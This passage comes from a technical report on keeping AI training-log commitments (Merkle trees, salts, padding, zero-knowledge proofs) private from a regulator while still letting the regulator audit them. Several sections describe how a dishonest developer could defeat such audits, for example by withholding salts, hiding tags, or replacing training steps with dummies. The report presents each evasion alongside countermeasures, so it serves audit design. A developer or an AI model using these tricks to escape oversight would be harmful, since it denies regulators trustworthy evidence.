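With k4567, the regulator can compute the salts for records 4 to 7 and no others, because nobody can feasibly compute a key from the keys below it. For records 2 to 5, the developer sends k23 and k45. In a log of 2^20 records, the developer needs to send at most 38 keys, or 1,216 bytes, for any unbroken range.

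A key tree also lets the developer decide which parts of a manifest the regulator can test. In the earlier example with a public dataset, the largest block that matched covered 2,097,152 documents. If the developer had salted that manifest, it could release the block's salts by sending one 32-byte key instead of 67 megabytes, and keep the rest of the manifest hidden. The regulator would download the documents, compute their salted leaves and check the resulting hash against the block's hash in the proof path.

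### When a salt is missing

A developer that loses s5 can't open record 5, even if it still has the record. It can open the other records only if it kept a copy of h5, which it can no longer recompute. If the developer loses the only copy of a master key, it can't open any of the log. It can guard against this by splitting the key among several custodians, none of whom can read the log alone.

The regulator can't distinguish a lost salt from a withheld one. A developer that falsified record 5 would have reason to claim that a disk failure destroyed s5. The regulator should therefore count a missing salt as a failed check, unless the developer reported the loss before it knew which records the regulator would draw.

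Someone else can also hold the salt. *Trust but Verify: Cryptographic Data Privacy for Mobility Management* (Tsao, Yang and colleagues, 2021) proposes this for ride-hailing companies that report to a city. After each trip, the passenger sends the company a random value, and the company returns a signed hash of that value and the trip's details as a receipt. The company later commits to all its trips in a Merkle tree. If it can't prove that a passenger's trip is in the tree, the passenger gives the receipt to the city, which fines the company and rewards the passenger.

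A publisher that licenses its archive to an AI developer could ask for similar receipts. The publisher would then have a copy of each salt, so the developer could no longer say it can't open the publisher's records because a salt was lost. But a website owner whose pages the developer collected without asking would have no receipt. Tsao and colleagues also assume that passengers report honestly, and they need a separate check, based on traffic counts, to catch invented trips.

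Destroying a salt to erase a person's data is simple if the developer stores salts individually. If it derives them all from one key, deleting s5 doesn't help, because the key can produce it again. With a key tree, the developer can delete k, k4567, k45 and s5, and keep s4, k67 and k0123. The keys it keeps still produce every other salt, and they are in the same positions as the hashes in record 5's proof path. In a log of 2^20 records, a thousand erasures would leave the developer with at most about 10,000 keys, or 320 kilobytes. It must also delete the old keys from its backups.

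Stolen salts do lasting damage because the developer can't take back the proofs it has already sent. If someone steals the master key in 2030, anyone with the key and a proof from 2026 can start guessing the records behind the proof's hashes.

### What the regulator can no longer check alone

Without salts, a regulator can on its own search a manifest's leaf hashes for a novel, as anyone can with the hashes that Liu and Sharma's trainer publishes. Salts make this search impossible, even if the regulator has every leaf hash and an exact copy of the novel.

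*Spam Prevention Using zk-SNARKs for Anonymous Peer-to-Peer Content Sharing Systems* (Inselvini, 2019) uses the same effect to protect anonymous authors. A gatekeeper approves each post by signing its hash before the author publishes it. With a plain hash, the gatekeeper could recognise the post later and work out who wrote it, so the author adds a secret value. A copyright holder wants to recognise a known text from its hash, which is what Inselvini's scheme prevents.

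With a salted manifest, the regulator has to ask the developer whether the novel is in it. The developer can prove that it is by opening the record, but the regulator has to take a "no" on trust.

A compromise is to let the regulator test documents only with the developer's help. The developer uses a secret key to compute a tag for each document and gives the regulator the full list of tags when it commits to the manifest. Anyone without the key sees only random-looking strings. For ten billion documents, the list is 320 gigabytes at 32 bytes per tag. To test a novel, the regulator asks the developer for the novel's tag and looks for it in the list.

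The developer could hide the novel by returning a false tag. A verifiable random function, which is a keyed function with a matching public key, can prevent this. The developer attaches a short proof to each tag, and the regulator uses the public key to check that the tag is correct.

The regulator may not want to reveal which novel it is investigating. It can hide the novel from the developer by blinding the request:

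1. The regulator converts the novel into a number x in a suitable mathematical group and picks a random number r.
2. It sends the developer x^r, which looks random.
3. The developer raises this to its secret key k and returns x^(rk), with a proof that it used the right key.
4. The regulator removes r by raising the result to the power 1/r. This gives x^k, the novel's tag.

The developer never sees x or the tag, but it can count the requests. If it answers at most a thousand a day, testing 10 million candidates would take 27 years, but a regulator could check a few hundred disputed books in a day.

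The tags must match the manifest, however. A developer could include a novel in the manifest but leave its tag off the tag list. If each record includes its document's tag, the regulator can check the tags of the records it opens against the list. If 1% of the tags were missing, an audit of 299 random records would very probably detect the problem, but it would almost certainly overlook a single missing novel. As with ordinary hashes, the regulator also needs exactly the same text as the developer.

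### What salts leave open

Salts stop a reader from confirming a guess about record 4, but the reader can still make a good guess from record 5. Salts also don't hide anything in the opened records, so a random sample reveals as much about the data mix as it would without salts. The proof still contains the tree size and leaf index as plain numbers.

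## Can the number and order of records be hidden as well?

A developer can hide the number of records by adding dummy records, and their order by shuffling the leaves. Both methods take little compute and work well against someone who sees a single proof. They are less effective against a regulator that opens hundreds of records, and they can interfere with an honest audit.

### Padding the log

Suppose a log has 975,000 records. If the developer adds 73,576 dummy records, the log grows by about 7.5% and the tree has exactly 2^20 leaves, so the proof gives the tree size as 1,048,576. What a reader learns from that size depends on the padding rule, which the reader may well know.

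| Padding rule | Leaves in the tree | What the tree size shows | Longest path |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 975,000 | Exactly 975,000 records | 20 hashes |
| Next multiple of 100,000 | 1,000,000 | 900,001 to 1,000,000 records | 20 hashes |
| Next power of two | 1,048,576 | 524,289 to 1,048,576 records | 20 hashes |
| Same capacity for all developers | 4,294,967,296 (2^32) | No more than 4.3 billion records | 32 hashes |

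Padding to a power of two leaves a reader's estimate of tokens or compute uncertain by a factor of two. The overhead can also be much more than 7.5%, because a log that has just passed a power of two nearly doubles in length.

A shared capacity reveals only an upper limit on the number of records. It makes the inclusion path 384 bytes longer, but the developer has to fill more than four billion places, mostly with dummies. If the developer derives the dummies' salts from a key, the gaming card from the earlier examples could hash all the dummies and the tree above them in a few seconds, and the developer can recompute the dummies instead of storing them.

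### Why dummies have to look random

Many blockchain designs use sparse Merkle trees, which have far more leaves than entries. In *Wrapless* (2025), a protocol for bitcoin-backed loans, every empty leaf holds the same known value, so anyone can compute the hash of an empty pair, an empty block of four, and so on. *Plasma Cash* (2019), a design for blockchain payments, describes how to save space by leaving these hashes out of the proof and marking their places with single bits. Those bits show anyone reading the proof which blocks are empty.

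Filling the empty leaves with a known value would defeat the purpose of padding a training log. Suppose the tree with eight leaves has only five records. The path for record 4 is h5, h67 and h0123. If h5 and h67 are the known hashes of an empty leaf and an empty pair, the reader knows that the log ends at record 4. In the log of 975,000 records, nine of the 20 hashes in the last record's path would be known constants. The blocks under them add up to 73,576 empty leaves, and the reader can subtract these from the tree's 1,048,576 leaves to get the exact number of records.

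The developer can prevent this by hashing each dummy with its own secret salt, as it does with real records. As a shortcut, Entriken suggests replacing each whole unused block with one random value. The reader can't tell 32 random bytes from the hash of a block full of records. Nine random values could replace all 73,576 dummies, and 21 would fill the rest of a tree with 2^32 places.

Entriken's own tree has no fixed capacity. It stores the records in blocks of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and a random value replaces everything after the last block. A path's length depends on the record's number, not the length of the log. The path can be up to twice as long, so record 900,000 would need about 40 hashes instead of 20.

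The shortcut fails when a regulator asks for a leaf inside a random block. To open it, the developer would have to find two inputs that hash to the random value, which is infeasible. The developer can only refuse and say that the block is empty, and as with a lost salt, the regulator couldn't tell whether that was true. Refusals wouldn't look suspicious, since an audit of 299 random leaves in the padded log would include about 21 dummies even if the developer were honest.

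The developer can avoid this by computing the block's value as the hash of the word "pad", the block's position and a secret salt. This value looks random until the developer reveals the salt. Revealing it proves that the block has no records under it, because a pair of real hashes that produced the same value would be a collision. The regulator then learns that the entire block is empty, which reveals part of the layout.

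### Decoys in digital credentials

The IETF's SD-JWT standard for digital credentials calls dummies "decoy digests". The issuer makes each one by hashing a secure random number and gives the holder nothing to open it with.

In one of the standard's examples, which has no decoys, a person discloses US nationality, but the credential contains two hashes under "nationalities", so the checker can infer that the person has another one. If every credential had four hashes there, the checker would learn only that the person has at most four nationalities. The standard's rule for hiding order covers only named claims, so hashes in a list, such as the nationalities, stay in their original places.

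A regulator should insist that every leaf can be opened, either as a record or as a decoy. Decoys in a credential don't need to be opened because the checker trusts the issuer, but a regulator can't trust the developer in the same way.

### Shuffled and keyed positions

Dummies at the end of a log don't hide the number of real records from someone who sees several openings. The real records occupy the first 975,000 positions, so the highest index among ten randomly opened records gives their number to within about 9%, as in the German tank problem. The developer should shuffle the records and dummies together in a secret random order. The leaf index is then unrelated to time, and the neighbouring leaf could be any record in the log.

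Dummies scattered among the records can't share a block value, so the developer needs all 73,576 of them. Shuffling also doesn't hide the count from a regulator that opens leaves at random. If it opens 299, it can estimate the number of records to within about 3% from the share that are dummies.

The developer can also compute each position with a secret key. *CONIKS* (Melara, Blankstein and colleagues, 2015) does this for a directory in which users of a messaging service look up each other's encryption keys. The provider computes an entry's position from the username, using a function closely related to the verifiable random function described earlier. An attacker therefore can't hash a list of likely names to see which would end up next to a known user.

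The function gives each username only one valid position, so the provider can't store two different keys for the same person. A developer could use step numbers in place of usernames. If the regulator asked for step 437,000, the developer would prove where that record belongs and open it. The developer couldn't keep a second version elsewhere in the tree.

Keyed positions alone don't hide the number of entries. A CONIKS tree branches only as far as needed to separate its entries, so doubling their number makes the paths about one level longer. Erbsen (2015), in *Another Take At Public Key Distribution*, calculates that 1,024 lookups spread evenly over the tree would reveal the number of users to within 4%. Someone who could look up usernames but not choose positions would need about 7,100 lookups to cover the tree that evenly.

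Melara and colleagues let the provider add any number of dummy users, so that lookups show only an upper limit on the number of real users. In a reply to Erbsen, Perrin (2015) suggests padding the directory to a large constant size, such as a billion users, rearranging it for every new version and limiting the number of lookups. Perrin adds that this is harder if outsiders check every change between versions, because the dummies then have to join, change their keys and leave like real users.

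A developer that hands over hourly roots has a similar problem. In the earlier example, the log gained 600 records an hour, and a 17-minute stop reduced that by 170. If the developer added dummies so that the log grew by exactly 700 leaves every hour, it would hide both the stops and the midday slowdown, but the log would be about a sixth longer.

### What a log loses without time order

With keyed positions, new records can go anywhere in the tree, so consistency proofs no longer work. In CONIKS, each signed root includes a hash of the previous one. This fixes the order of the roots but not of the entries added between them.

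A regulator with daily roots could still date a record to within a day if the developer proved that the record was absent from Monday's tree and present in Tuesday's. But the regulator would have to check the record again in later trees to be sure that it hadn't changed, as CONIKS users' software does with their keys. The regulator would also have to rely on the step numbers in the records to order two steps from the same day.

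### Zero-knowledge sets

In 2003, Micali, Rabin and Kilian introduced zero-knowledge sets, which let a developer prove that an item is or isn't in a set without revealing anything else, even the set's size. *Mercurial Commitments with Applications to Zero-Knowledge Sets* (Chase, Healy and colleagues, 2009) explains how the construction works.

The tree has a place for every possible 256-bit hash of an item, which is far too many to compute. Each node is a hard or soft commitment to the two below it, and the reader can't tell which kind it is. A hard commitment can be opened only to its true content. A soft commitment can never be opened, but the developer can later "tease" it to any content. Teasing is a weaker proof, which guarantees only that the commitment can't be opened to anything else.

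The developer uses one soft commitment for each empty block. If a publisher asks whether a novel is in a data manifest and it is not, the developer proceeds as follows:

1. Find the soft commitment for the empty block where the novel would belong.
2. Create new commitments from there down to the novel's place, with an empty leaf at the bottom.
3. Tease every commitment on the path from the root to the empty leaf.

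To prove that the novel is present, the developer would have to open every commitment on the path, which soft commitments don't allow, so it can't prove the novel both present and absent. The developer can fill in an empty block when somebody asks about it, unlike with Entriken's random values. A proof of absence also discloses no other titles, as it would in a sorted manifest.

The drawback is that the proofs are large and require a lot of computation. For each level, a reader must check seven numbers, with seven exponentiations (raising a large number to a large power). With 256 levels and numbers of 2,048 bits, a proof takes up about 459 kilobytes, compared with 640 bytes for an ordinary path of 20 hashes. For 975,000 records, the developer must compute up to 499 million commitments. That may be acceptable for a few disputed books but not for routine audits.

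The answers can also reveal the log's size, however little the proofs reveal. If the items are step numbers, the regulator can ask whether the log contains step 500,000, then step 750,000, and so on, and find the last step after about 20 answers.

A zero-knowledge set rules out contradictory answers, but it doesn't ensure that the developer knew the whole set when it committed. A developer might, for example, copy a rival's commitment and pass on the rival's answers as its own. *Secure Database Commitments and Universal Arguments of Quasi Knowledge* (Chase and Visconti, 2012) describes a scheme in which the developer must also prove at the start that it knows the entire database.

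This proof has to be short, because a long one would reveal the size. Chase and Visconti's scheme achieves this without a maximum size and needs only collision-resistant hash functions. However, the developer and regulator have to exchange several messages when the developer commits, and the developer has to prove a statement about the whole database. The scheme is mainly a theoretical result, but it shows that hiding the size doesn't require weaker security.

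### Proving order without positions

A regulator may need to know that one event came before another, for example that a safety test came before the next stage of training. *Verifiable Member and Order Queries on a List in Zero-Knowledge* (Ghosh, Ohrimenko and Tamassia, 2014) shows how to prove this without revealing either event's position.

The developer stores the records in a zero-knowledge set, each with a commitment to its rank in the list. The commitments are homomorphic, which means that multiplying two of them gives a commitment to the sum of their numbers, and dividing them gives the difference. If the test has rank i and the training stage has rank j, the regulator computes

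C(j) / (C(i) × C(1)) = C(j − i − 1).

The developer then proves in zero knowledge that the number in this commitment is not negative, so j must be greater than i. Without the subtraction of 1, a dishonest developer could give every record the same rank. All the differences would then be zero, and the developer could prove any order.

The regulator learns which of the two events came first but not how many records lie between them. The proof contains a zero-knowledge-set proof for each record, so it would exceed 900 kilobytes at the sizes above. Ghosh and colleagues also offer a much more efficient version, in which the size of the proof depends only on the number of records queried. That version requires an honest owner to build the list, so it doesn't suit a log that the developer writes itself.

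### Proving the total without the count

Hiding the number of records can defeat the purpose of an audit. A regulator can't check whether a run used more than 10^25 operations without knowing how much training took place. Dummy leaves also let a dishonest developer hide records. If every leaf must open as a record or a dummy, the developer can't relabel a record after the regulator draws it, but it can still replace a real training step with a dummy before it commits.

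The regulator doesn't need the number of records, however, if it can check the total compute directly. Cryptocurrency exchanges face a similar task when they prove how much they owe their customers without revealing how many customers they have. According to slides by Falzon, El Khiyaoui and colleagues, a 2018 scheme leaked the number of customers. DAPOL hid that number in 2020 but had a flaw in its padding, and DAPOL+ fixed the flaw in 2021 but made the paths longer.

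silversixpence-crypto's *Spec for dapol codebase* describes an open-source version of DAPOL+. Each leaf contains a hash and a commitment to the customer's balance t:

C = g^t × h^b

Here g and h are public values, and b is a secret number that hides the balance. Each parent node contains the product of the two commitments below it, which is a commitment to the sum of their balances. The root therefore commits the exchange to the total it owes. Padding nodes have salted hashes and commitments to zero, so they look like the others but add nothing to the total. The exchange assigns customers to positions in the tree by shuffling them or using a key, and publishes only the root.

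In a training log, each record would have a commitment to its number of operations. The developer could then open the total in the root for the regulator, which would learn the total compute but not the number of records. A third party that obtained an inclusion proof would learn neither. The developer could also keep the total secret and use a range proof, a zero-knowledge proof that a committed number is within certain limits, to show that the total is at most 10^25 operations.

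The software supports range proofs for numbers of up to 64 bits, which is too few for 10^25. Counting in units of 10^15 operations solves this, because the threshold is then only 10 billion.

DAPOL+ needs far fewer resources than a zero-knowledge set. At the default height of 32, the hashes and commitments in a path take up about 2 kilobytes, and the range proofs add to that. Memory is a bigger burden, since silversixpence-crypto estimates about 300 gigabytes for 100 million customers. The exchange also has to choose new secret numbers for every report. If it reused b, anyone with both commitments could divide one by the other and guess how much the customer's balance had changed.

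Range proofs also stop a developer from lowering the total with negative numbers. *TAP* (2022), a system for checking data services, describes range proofs on the sums in such trees. Suppose all the records are the same size, and the developer gives one leaf a negative number large enough to cancel 1% of the total. Every block containing this leaf has a negative sum unless it holds at least about 1% of the records. If each commitment in a path needs a range proof, the developer can't produce valid proofs for any record in a block with a negative sum. An audit of 299 random records would expose the trick with 95% probability.

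Dummies make random audits less efficient, especially when the tree's shared capacity is large. With 975,000 records in 2^32 places, only about one leaf in 4,400 is a real record. A regulator that knows the total number of operations can avoid drawing dummies by sampling operations instead of leaves, because dummies contain no operations. It picks a random number between 1 and the total, and the developer opens the record in which the running total reaches that number. Range proofs on the sums to the left of the path confirm that it is the right record.

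Neither method catches a developer that replaced real steps with dummies before committing. A customer who checks their balance may complain if an exchange has left it out, but nobody will complain about a missing training step. If the developer has to record a hash of the model before and after each step, missing steps leave a break in the chain. But removing 100,000 steps in a row would leave only one break, and an audit that compared 299 random records with their predecessors would have about a 1 in 3,300 chance of finding it.

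## Can inclusion be proved without showing the path?

A developer can prove that a record is in the log without showing the record, its position or any sibling hash. The developer runs the regulator's check itself and sends a zero-knowledge proof that the check succeeded. The regulator sees only the root and a statement of the form "some record under this root satisfies P", where P is a condition both sides agreed on. Unlike a zero-knowledge set, this works with an ordinary hash tree.

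### From a path to a proof

Suppose record 5 in the log of eight salted records also lists a safety test on 12 February, and the regulator wants proof that a safety test took place before 1 March.

1. The developer and the regulator agree on a short program. Its public input is the root, and its private inputs are a record, a salt, a leaf index and a path.
2. The program hashes the salt and the record to get the leaf, climbs the tree and checks that it arrives at the root. It also checks that the record notes a safety test before 1 March.
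3. Software turns the program into a list of equations, called constraints, over a finite field. This is a set of whole numbers that wrap round at a large prime, as the hours on a clock wrap round at twelve.
4. The developer runs the program on record 5, s5, the number 5 and the hashes h4, h67 and h0123. From all the intermediate values, the software computes a short proof that the developer knows numbers satisfying every equation.
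5. The regulator checks the proof against the root, usually in milliseconds.

If the log contained no such test, the developer would need a hash collision to satisfy the equations. The path has to be checked inside the program. *ShadowPath* (Herbke, Rieder and colleagues, 2026) explains why for a similar check on digital credentials: if the verifier checks the path, it sees the path, and if the prover checks it outside the proof, the verifier has to trust the prover.

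The proof reveals nothing about the private inputs because somebody without them could produce a fake that looks just like it. In Groth16, a widely used proof system, making such a fake requires the secret random numbers used to generate the public parameters. Anyone who keeps those numbers can also "prove" false statements, so the developer must not generate the parameters alone. Herbke and colleagues generated their parameters on their own computer and therefore restrict them to testing. For real use, several parties, including the regulator, would each contribute randomness, and the result is safe if at least one of them destroys its share. Hash-based proof systems such as Plonky2 avoid this setup, according to *ZKPU* (2026), a design for hardware that generates proofs.

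The regulator also has to check the program, because a missing equation can make a proof worthless. In *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) tested a program for proving a language model's calculations and found that their reworked version did not tie the values of the model's weights to the claim, so the proof still passed when they changed the weights.

### One record or all of them

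The statement about the safety test needs only one record, since a single example proves that something exists. For a log of 2^20 records, the program computes 21 hashes.

The statement "the compute fields of all records sum to less than 10^25" is different. If the developer could choose which records to feed in, it would leave out enough of them to stay under the limit. The program therefore has to read every record, rebuild the entire tree and compare the result with the root, which takes 2,097,151 hashes. A claim that no record mentions a certain book also requires reading them all. (The tree with committed sums described earlier avoids this work for totals, because its root already commits to the sum.)

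Random audits need a different statement. If the regulator asked 299 times for proof that some record is accurate, the developer could use the same accurate record every time. The regulator should instead name a leaf index for each check and make it a public input. If the index must also stay secret, the developer can commit to a secret key in advance. The program can then compute the index from that key and a random number the regulator sends later, so neither side can choose the record.

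### Why the hash function matters

SHA-256 is fast on ordinary processors but takes a lot of computation to prove, because it mostly shifts, rotates and combines individual bits, while a proof system works with additions and multiplications in a finite field. To take the "exclusive or" of two bits a and b, the program has to compute a + b − 2ab, and it needs another equation for each bit to ensure that the bit is 0 or 1. SHA-256 works on 32-bit words, so a single operation on two words takes dozens of equations, and the function has 64 rounds of such operations.

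Poseidon, a hash function designed for proofs, uses field arithmetic throughout. Its main step raises a number to a small power, such as the fifth power, which takes three multiplications.

*Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025), a proposal for arms control between the United States and Russia, reports that proving a leaf is in a Merkle tree takes about 826,000 constraints with SHA-256 and 4,050 with a version of Poseidon that hashes eight values at a time. If Poseidon hashes pairs, as in the trees described here, it still needs over 110 times fewer constraints than SHA-256. The proposal nevertheless uses SHA-256 together with a Russian hash function, because each government prefers its own standard.

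AI regulators may have a similar preference, since existing RFC 9162 logs use SHA-256 and Poseidon has had much less scrutiny. A developer could commit to both a SHA-256 root and a Poseidon root, but the regulator would need evidence that the two trees hold the same records, for instance from opening a random sample in both.

Long records also add computation. A 5-kilobyte document fills 79 SHA-256 blocks, while the 20 hashes above it take only 40. Hashing the date, source and licence separately from the text reduces this work, because a program checking the licence doesn't have to process the text.

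With Poseidon, hiding one path takes a fraction of a second. *Censorship-Resistant Sealed-Bid Auctions on Blockchains* (2026) uses Groth16 to prove that a bidder is on a list without showing which entry is theirs:

| Places in the tree | Hashes in the path | Time to make the proof |
|---|---|---|
| 256 (2^8) | 8 | 47 milliseconds |
| 65,536 (2^16) | 16 | 73 milliseconds |
| 16.8 million (2^24) | 24 | 103 milliseconds |
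| 4.3 billion (2^32) | 32 | 159 milliseconds |

Checking each proof takes about one millisecond. Based on these figures, generating a proof for a log of 2^20 records should take about 90 milliseconds, or 27 seconds for an audit of 299 records, plus the time needed for whatever P checks.

Herbke and colleagues tested a system that proves a credential is still valid without showing its place in the issuer's registry. For a path of 50 hashes, the program had 15,303 constraints, and an Apple M2 Pro took 372 milliseconds to make the proof and 3.7 milliseconds to check it. The proof is 388 bytes long, compared with about 2,400 bytes for the 50 hashes it hides and 640 bytes for an ordinary path of 20 SHA-256 hashes. They also tried a flatter tree with five levels, but making a proof took nearly six times as long because each level was much harder to check.

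Proving statements about the whole log takes far more computation. In the auction tests, each extra hash added about 4.7 milliseconds, so rebuilding a tree of 2^20 records would take roughly 2.7 hours with Poseidon. SHA-256 would take 110 times as long, or more than 12 days. The developer would probably also have to split the work into several proofs and combine them, because a single proof of that size needs a great deal of memory.

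### Public and private sampling

In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025) put both kinds of inclusion proof into one system and measured the difference between them. Their trainer commits to a dataset with a Merkle tree, then proves for every training step that it took the batch from that tree and updated the model correctly. To reduce computation, the system uses LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains small add-on matrices and leaves the original model unchanged.

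In public mode, the trainer and verifier each use a shared random seed to determine which examples belong in each batch, and the trainer reveals those examples' Merkle paths. In private mode, the trainer proves in zero knowledge that it knows paths leading from the examples to the root.

| | Public mode | Private mode |
|---|---|---|
| Text of the examples | Hidden | Hidden |
| Position of each example, and the step that used it | Shown | Hidden |
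| Leaf hashes and sibling hashes | Shown | Hidden |
| Whether the run kept to its quotas | Shown | Shown |
| Can outsiders recompute the batches? | Yes | No |
| Time to prove one step | 16.8 seconds | 17.9 seconds |
| Size of the proof for one step | 220 kilobytes | 238 kilobytes |

The quotas limit how many examples of each type the trainer may use, such as 600 medical examples per epoch. In private mode, the verifier learns that the trainer stayed within the quotas. The verifier can also ask for a total, but not for the examples themselves.

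In public mode, if a run uses each example once, the verifier gets the leaf hash of every example in the dataset and the step at which the model trained on it. At 64 examples per step, a run gets through a dataset of 200,000 examples in 3,125 steps. Because the leaves have no salts, anyone with a copy of an example and its metadata could compute its hash and look it up.

Hiding all this takes only about 6% more time and 8% more space, because most of the work goes into proving the training step itself. For 10,000 steps, the proofs would take about 50 hours instead of 47 if the trainer made them one after another. The verifier can check the combined proof for the whole run in under 200 milliseconds.

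Akgül and colleagues also trained an adversary to guess from the proofs whether a hidden batch contained a given example. It scored 0.500, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. One adversary's failure is weaker evidence than the mathematical guarantee, but the test would have exposed an obvious mistake in the software.

Because outsiders can't replay private batches, Akgül and colleagues suggest mixing the modes, for example by making every tenth epoch public. But if the leaves are unsalted and every epoch covers the whole dataset, a single public epoch reveals all the leaf hashes, and only the order of the examples in the other epochs stays secret.

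### Proofs over training

Xia and colleagues give more detailed figures for the time and memory needed to prove training steps. They list the model size in Akgül and colleagues' tests as not reported, so those timings are hard to compare with others. With a system called VeriLoRA, one LoRA step on a model with 7 billion parameters took 38 seconds to prove for an input of 64 tokens and 253 seconds for 2,048 tokens. Proving took 5,000 to 11,000 times as long as the step itself. For a model with 13 billion parameters, proving a step on the longer input took 327 seconds and needed more memory than a 40-gigabyte graphics card has.

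If proving a step is 5,000 times slower than running it, proving every step of a two-month training run would take over 800 years on the same hardware. Xia and colleagues therefore list "commit first, prove later" as a direction for research. The developer commits to its intermediate results during training and proves only a random sample of steps. Proving 299 steps at 253 seconds each would take 21 hours. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues' architecture for frontier training also starts with frequent commitments.

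Some systems save time by proving less. *ZKPROV* (2025) ties a model to an authorised dataset without proving every training step, relying instead on signed metadata about the dataset. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) leaves out the training. The developer commits to a finished checkpoint, the auditor chooses some texts, and the developer proves how well the model predicts them.

The time this method takes doesn't depend on the length of the training run. Liang and colleagues estimate 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for 13 billion, by adding up separate measurements of the model's main operations. They cite an earlier system that needed 882 seconds to prove a single training step on an image classifier with 10 million parameters. But the result describes the finished model, so it is at best indirect evidence about the records in the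 log. For example, an unusually low loss on one text suggests, but doesn't prove, that the developer trained on it.

### What still leaks

Every proof comes with its root, so a reader can tell which proofs concern the same log. The reader also needs to know the statement being proved, which can itself reveal information. A proof that no record of type "sandbox escape" has a severity above 3 reveals that the developer keeps such records and grades them. Ismayilov (2026), whose system *zQR* puts proofs into QR codes, likewise warns that a proof program's structure might reveal what kind of application it serves.

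Public inputs can make the guessing attack possible again. In Herbke and colleagues' system, each proof includes a fresh value computed by hashing the hidden credential's identifier with numbers the verifier knows. A verifier with a candidate identifier can compute the same hash and check whether it matches the value in the proof. Fresh values stop verifiers from matching two proofs directly, but they don't protect an identifier that a verifier can guess. A developer that published an unsalted hash of a record next to its proof would also let verifiers test guesses, even if the proof hid the path completely.

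Response time may also reveal information. A proof about the whole log takes longer for a longer log, unless the program always processes the same number of places. Akgül and colleagues padded each proof to a fixed time in some of their runs. Outsiders who see when proofs arrive can also tell that the regulator has become interested in a particular run.

The length of a Groth16 proof doesn't depend on the tree's depth, but hash-based proofs usually grow with the amount of computation. Xia and colleagues measured non-Groth16 proofs of a language model's calculations, which grew from 12.7 megabytes for a 64-token input to 18.1 megabytes for a 1,024-token input. Anyone who saw such a proof could use its size to estimate the length of the hidden input.

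Even with Groth16, the program reveals how many tree levels it can handle. A program for 20 levels implies a log of at most 2^20 records. The developer can avoid disclosing this size limit by using a much deeper tree than it needs, as Herbke and colleagues do with 50 levels for a registry of at most a million entries.

### Narrowing down a hidden value

The answers themselves also add up, as they did when the regulator narrowed down the share of news sites in the data. Suppose a run used 3.8 × 10^24 operations, and the regulator knows only that the total is between 10^24 and 10^26. It asks whether the total is below a certain value, and the developer proves the answer each time:

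| Question: is the total below... | Answer | Remaining range (10^24 operations) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 × 10^24? | Yes | 1 to 10 |
| 3.16 × 10^24? | No | 3.16 to 10 |
| 5.62 × 10^24? | Yes | 3.16 to 5.62 |
| 4.22 × 10^24? | Yes | 3.16 to 4.22 |
| 3.65 × 10^24? | No | 3.65 to 4.22 |
| 3.92 × 10^24? | Yes | 3.65 to 3.92 |
| 3.79 × 10^24? | No | 3.79 to 3.92 |

After seven answers, the regulator knows the total to within 4%, although each proof reveals only a yes or a no.

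This also works when records are salted. If the regulator can ask any yes-or-no question about record 4, it can number the 10 million candidates and find the right one with 24 questions, because each answer rules out half of the remaining candidates. Exact totals reveal even more, because the regulator can ask for the sum of all records, then for the sum of all except record 4, and subtract to get the value of record 4.

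Fixing the questions in advance limits what the regulator can learn. If it may ask only whether the total is below 10^25, it learns one bit, however often it asks about the same log. Even with ten fixed thresholds between 10^24 and 10^26, it can only place the total in one of 11 ranges, each with an upper end about 1.5 times its lower end. If it could choose each of the ten thresholds after seeing the previous answer, it could determine the total to within half a percent.

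The threshold should be a constant in the program. If it is a public input, the regulator can reuse the same program with different thresholds to find the hidden value by binary search. The developer can also combine 20 rules into a single statement that the run complies with all of them, which reveals one bit instead of 20. But if the developer can't prove that statement, the regulator doesn't learn which rule the run broke.

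A developer that knows the questions in advance may arrange its run to pass the audit. Liang and colleagues reduce this risk by having the auditor choose the type of test and the acceptable range of scores before the developer commits to its model, but reveal the test texts only afterwards. For a training log, the rules could likewise fix the condition P in advance and require the records to be drawn at random later.

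### Records that nobody reads

A zero-knowledge proof can't keep a record secret from an official who needs to read it. Everything the regulator wants to know has to be in P, and a program can easily compare dates or add up numbers but can't easily decide whether an engineer's note sounds worrying. A language model could make that judgement inside the proof, but one system that Xia and colleagues describe takes close to 15 minutes to prove one pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens. The regulator would also have to trust the model's judgement without seeing the note.

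A proof also can't show that the log's records are true. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a weather report. Cryptography can show that the report came from a certain website, but not that it really rained in New York. Likewise, a developer that falsely recorded 24 billion tokens can give a valid proof that the log's total is below 25 billion.

Hiding the records makes such a lie harder to discover. A regulator that has only a proof knows just that the recorded total is under the limit, so it can't compare record 5's token count with outside evidence. If it has doubts, it can still demand an ordinary opening of record 5.

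## What would the training-log designs proposed so far reveal?

In most of the training-log designs published since 2020, the regulator learns less from the proof paths than from what the developer has to hand over with them, such as checkpoints, settings, lists of hashes or reports about individual people. One design sends its root to a single regulator, while others put commitments on a public ledger that anyone can study.

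### Settings, data and checkpoints in one tree

In *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks*, Christian Berghoff of Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) sets out to expose poisoned training data, meaning examples that an attacker planted to manipulate the model. The developer hashes five kinds of information into one tree and signs the root:

1. Metadata, including the number of training steps and checkpoints.
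2. The architecture, including the number of neurons in each layer.
3. The training method, including the optimiser, the hyperparameters and the random seeds.
4. The size of the training set and a numbered list with the hash of every item in it.
5. For each checkpoint, the step number, the model's weights (its parameters) and the numbers of the items used before the next checkpoint.

In a partial check, the regulator repeats the training for only a sample of the transitions between checkpoints. Berghoff writes that hashes from the inner levels of the tree leak nothing about the data.

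For the proof paths, this is nearly true. The checkpoints form a binary tree, so opening one gives the regulator the hash of its neighbour. But that hash covers all the neighbour's weights, which are millions of numbers that nobody can guess. The regulator could compute the weights by continuing the training only if it also had the data for the next transition.

The partial check leaks far more through the list of items. The regulator has to check the first four kinds of information in full, whichever transitions it picks, so it receives all the settings, the size of the training set and an unsalted hash of every item. A journalist with this list could compute one hash of an article and test it against the whole training set, instead of against a single neighbouring leaf. The list takes up only 320 megabytes for 10 million documents.

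Predictable documents are especially exposed because an attacker can check each guess against the entire list. If the training set contains a bank's form letters that differ only in a nine-digit account number, an attacker can recover every customer's number with the same billion guesses needed to recover one.

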